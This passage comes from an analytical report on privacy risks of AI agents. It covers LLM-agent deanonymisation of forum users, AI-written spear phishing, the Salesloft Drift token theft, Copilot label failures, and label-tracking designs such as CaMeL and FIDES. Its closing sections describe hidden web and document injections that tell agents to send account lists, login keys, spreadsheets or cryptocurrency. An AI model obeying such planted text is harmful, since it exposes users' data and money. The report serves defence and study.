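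Du, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Data Privacy* that such inferences can identify an anonymous writer. Lermen and colleagues measured how often this works. They started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. A model summarised each user's posts. The researchers removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers from the summary, then gave it to an agent that could search the web.

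The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name in nearly all the other cases, so nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which works out to at most about $6 per correct name.

These people had published their identities, so they had probably been less careful than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. A second, smaller test is closer to the theft of a chat. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews in which an AI asked scientists how they use AI in their work. The agent tried to identify the scientists in the 33 interviews that discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct but could not confirm this. Redaction can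 remove a name and an employer, but a description of a research project may still lead to a published paper with the author's name on it.

For larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues replaced the web search with a fixed set of candidate profiles. A model extracts the revealing details from someone's posts, an embedding search finds the most similar candidates, and a stronger model compares them and gives a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of proposed matches were right, this method linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. An older method without language models linked 0.1 per cent. The embedding search alone linked 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from the stronger model's comparison of candidates.

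Writing style, too, can help identify an author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that attributes news articles to their authors by combining measurements of style with a model's reasoning. The agent can also suggest rewrites that make the author harder to recognise. A two-line email contains far less evidence of style than a news article.

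### Details that make fraud convincing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested how much personal details help a fraudster by sending deceptive emails to 101 participants. Of those sent a generic message, 12 per cent clicked the link. When an AI system had researched each person online and written the message to suit them, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for messages written by human experts.

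The trial probably overstates the effect of the personal details, because the generic message also differed from the others in other ways, and each group had only about 25 people. But the AI system used only what it could find on the public web. A thief with a stolen mailbox would also know which invoice is due and who is expected to send it.

### The Salesloft Drift theft, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, sold by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. It held tokens for those businesses' Salesforce accounts so that it could pass on what it learned. Many companies keep records of their own customers in Salesforce, and thieves stole the tokens and used them to copy those records. The tokens alone gave access, so the thieves did not have to deceive the agent's model.

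Google dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August 2025, and one of its analysts told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations might be affected. ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data* quotes Google as saying that the thieves exported large volumes of records and then searched them for secrets. According to Krebs on Security (2025), they were looking for keys to Amazon's cloud service and credentials for companies' private networks and the data storage service Snowflake.

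The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) described in detail how thieves stole data from its Salesforce account. They entered on 12 August and spent two days listing what the account held, counting the records and studying how the support team worked. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

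The text stolen from Cloudflare's support cases consisted of subject lines, correspondence and contact details. Cloudflare never asks customers to put keys in a support case, but they sometimes do anyway. The company searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign of misuse. The security company Zscaler lost similar material: names, job titles, phone numbers, commercial information and the plain text of support cases (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

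Cloudflare found the tokens by searching for their format and for random-looking text. The thieves had similar software, and some of their requests were labelled as coming from TruffleHog, a free program that scans text for secrets. If Cloudflare had run such a scan before the theft, it could have removed the tokens from the records. The scan would still have left the rest of the correspondence, including details of how customers had set up their systems and whom to contact about them. Cloudflare suspects that the thieves will use this information for targeted attacks on those customers.

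### What a thief learns about Ruth

A filter could catch some of the data in the context of Ruth's assistant, such as her bank account number. Suppose it removes all of that data, and a thief gets only the lines that nobody has marked as sensitive.

If the thief is her landlord, he could ask for the £1,300 a month she can afford instead of £1,240, an extra £720 over a year. Or he might decide that a tenant who has no salary and plans to leave anyway is not worth keeping.

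A fraudster who has never met Ruth learns that her rent rises from £1,150 to £1,240 in March and that her landlord is waiting for an answer. An email in the landlord's name that quotes both figures and gives new bank details for the March payment would look like the next message in the conversation. The note that Ruth likes short replies would help the fraudster write to the landlord in her name.

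### Why labels and filters fail

Most private text has never had a label. Ruth would not think of marking an email to her sister as confidential, and her mail program may not offer a way to do it. Companies can have software apply labels automatically, but a label normally belongs to a particular file or message. When an agent summarises a confidential file, the summary has no label unless the software adds one.

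That step can be unreliable. In May 2026 a Microsoft customer reported that replies written by Copilot received a sensitivity label only some of the time, depending on which button inserted the draft into the email (이경인, 2026, *New Outlook + Copilot draft*). This is one complaint on a support forum and concerned a single user in the organisation, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

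Software can also ignore a label that is present. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, although companies had set policies to keep such emails away from it. The fault, which came to light on 21 January 2026, affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the incoming emails that people were answering. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and changed the configuration for customers worldwide.

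The summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) refers to privacy breaches, but an AI system wrote it. Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, which is plausible, since each user's Copilot was reading that user's own mail. In EchoLeak and ReLeak, however, the attacker also worked through an authorised user's Copilot. A label that keeps confidential mail out of Copilot's context would limit what such an attack could take, but this label was not working for two of the most private folders in a mailbox.

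Filters don't need labels, because they search for patterns in the text itself. But a filter that is good at catching single items can be poor at cleaning a whole document. If a document contains 40 sensitive strings and a filter catches each one independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that it catches all of them is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

On average the filter misses two of the 40 strings. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all 40, it would have to catch each string 99.87 per cent of the time. In practice the misses are not independent. A filter with no pattern for British phone numbers will miss every one of them, so more documents have no misses than the formula predicts, and the others have more misses each. The calculation covers only strings with a recognisable pattern.

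### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed judging a disclosure by the norms of the setting the information came from, rather than starting by sorting data into sensitive and harmless. Every social setting, such as a family, a clinic or a tenancy, has norms about who may pass on what to whom. Under her approach, which she called contextual integrity, a disclosure respects privacy if it follows those norms.

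Nissenbaum's theory describes a disclosure by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The terms might be that the recipient keeps it in confidence, or that a law requires the disclosure. Suppose Ruth tells her sister in confidence what rent she could afford. If her assistant gives the landlord the same information about her, the disclosure is wrong because the recipient and the terms have changed.

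A label on the sentence cannot express this. If the sentence were marked "confidential", the assistant couldn't tell a debt adviser what Ruth can afford, which she might want it to do, and if it were marked "public", the assistant could tell the landlord. The same problem affects data that everyone agrees is sensitive. Ruth's bank statement is among the most private items in her context, yet a new letting agency may have a good reason to ask for it.

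The theory is harder to apply than a list of forbidden data types. The software has to identify which setting a piece of text came from, and an email address does not reveal that its owner is someone's sister. A model can often infer the setting from the messages, but an attacker who can plant text can also supply a false one, for example by claiming that the landlord is helping Ruth apply for a rent subsidy. People also disagree about the norms, as a property owner and a tenant may over whether a letting agency should mention one late payment. The most effective auditor in AgentPrivArena applied much the same test and still missed some leaks.

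### Following labels through a task

Two designs published in 2025 use ordinary software outside the model to track where each piece of data came from and who may see it, instead of relying on a model to judge each message. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES.

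CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task. The second reads emails, files and web pages and extracts the values the program needs, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, attaches to each value a record of its sources and permitted readers, and checks that record against a policy before each tool call. FIDES gives data one label for confidentiality and another for whether the source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. FIDES can also store a document outside the main model's context, so one confidential item does not restrict everything the agent does afterwards.

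If each piece of data is labelled with a list of permitted readers, only people on every list may read something that combines several pieces. Ruth and her sister may read the message about £1,300, and Ruth and the landlord may read the landlord's email. Only Ruth is on both lists, so the software will not send the landlord a reply that draws on both messages, though it will send one that draws only on his email and Ruth's own instructions. This would defeat the hidden passage in the landlord's email, which a list of approved recipients could not do.

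Emails are an easy case because the sender and recipients form a natural list of readers. Shared files have access settings that can serve the same purpose. Many other items in an agent's context have neither, so the designer must choose a default for them. The table shows how three possible defaults would affect the assistant's use of two such items in a reply to the landlord.

| Default for unmarked data | Memory note that Ruth lost her job | Clause on rent increases, from Ruth's copy of the tenancy agreement |
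|---|---|---|
| Public | Can go to the landlord | Can go to the landlord |
| Private to Ruth | Blocked | Blocked, although the landlord signed the agreement |
| Ask Ruth | Depends on whether she reads the question carefully | She answers a question with an obvious answer |

If the software treats unmarked data as public, the guarantee covers only data that someone has already marked, and an attacker can steal the rest. Treating unmarked data as private would stop the assistant from quoting a landlord's own contract to him. The software could ask the user instead, but people who are asked about every harmless clause learn to approve without reading.

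Published results don't show how much this choice would limit an agent in real use. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, only modestly fewer than the 84 per cent completed by an agent without protection. But AgentDojo has a small number of simulated tools, and the researchers had written policies for them. A real user connects tools from many makers and has years of mail and files that nobody has annotated.

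For an agent that reads strangers' messages, it is better to treat unmarked data as private by default, provided that the software can infer who may read most items from their recipients and sharing settings. That limits how many questions people have to answer. Someone still has to decide who may read the rest, which includes most of the agent's memory.

### The case for protecting only classified data

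Many companies protect only card numbers, passwords, health records and files labeled as sensitive. A good argument for this is that it limits false alarms. A card number ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so software can reject nine out of ten random numbers of the right length, but it has no such test for a private remark about rent.

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages a day, and 20 of them reveal something they shouldn't. A detector for ordinary private facts catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It raises 18 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only one alarm in 12 is right. Staff will soon stop reading the alarms. The company also has to pay for a capable second model to judge every message.

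The Drift theft supports this argument. The attackers took customer records from hundreds of organisations, and Google concluded that they mainly wanted the credentials in them. A working key gives immediate access to another system. Most sentences in a support case are worth nothing to anyone outside it, so a company with a limited budget should protect the key first.

That settles the order of priorities, but it doesn't justify leaving ordinary data unprotected. Sensitive data is not reliably classified, and Cloudflare's 104 tokens were in a free-text field that was never meant to hold tokens. Detection is also only one kind of protection. Returning only the field that Omar needs, searching only the landlord's messages or blocking images from unknown servers protects data without classifying it or creating alerts that someone has to read.

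False alarms also do less harm if the software responds mildly. The auditor in AgentPrivArena could replace a detail with something more general, where a stricter system would block the whole message. It cut the share of tasks with a leak by more than half, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The extra model still costs money to run, and a company might reasonably reserve it for messages that leave the organisation.

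The company's priorities may also differ from those of the people its data describes. A letting agency would lose little if a landlord learned that Ruth could pay £1,300, and she would pay the £720 herself.

### What criminals have been seen to seek

The Drift thieves used stolen tokens. There is much less evidence about criminals who use prompt injection, and most of it comes from searches of the public web for planted instructions.

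In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections.

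Few of these injections look like attempts at theft. The most common template tells the model to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections try to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 try to detect AI visitors and 1,500 try to improve someone's reputation. Site operators themselves had placed four fifths of the injections found in the web archive. The researchers also tested such text in 5,200 trials on 13 models. The highest success rate was 8 per cent, with small models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

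Google searched several editions of the same archive and found a few crude injections aimed at stealing data, some of which appeared to be experiments by the site's author. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* describes one injection meant to obtain the computer's list of user accounts and its folder of login keys. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Its count of malicious injections of all kinds rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

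*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports different proportions among pages that the security company's own products had flagged. The most common aims were to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), to destroy data (14.2 per cent) and to get past automated content checks (9.5 per cent). These shares almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so they may be based on very few pages. Only one of the 12 cases that Unit 42 describes sought data. Someone had put text at the bottom of a personal website to try to obtain a company's contact details, which would be ordinary data in most companies.

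All these searches would probably miss a competent thief. They cover only public web pages, whereas the best demonstrations against Copilot used email. They also depend largely on recognising typical wording, which EchoLeak avoided to get past Microsoft's filter.

Some criminals want money rather than data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. It is unclear whether the year's largest theft involving an AI tool used prompt injection. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange said the attackers used fake job interviews and one of its internal AI tools, but an intruder who has taken over an employee's account can give such a tool orders without prompt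 injection.

The clearest sign that attackers want ordinary data comes from criminal forums. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools sold there, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for agents. One sample contains a request for every spreadsheet the agent can find, another for financial data, and a third for passwords in local files. Sensitive data in a spreadsheet may be harder to recognise than a password, because a spreadsheet usually contains whatever its owner typed into it, in no set format.

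An advertisement shows what the seller thinks customers want, and the product may not work. Proofpoint doubts that agents would read the instructions in one of the PDF samples. It sells email security, so it benefits when people worry about the threat, yet it says it has not seen criminals use these methods regularly or on a large scale because deceiving people still works well enough. Neither Google nor Proofpoint identifies a victim who lost data to one of these injections.
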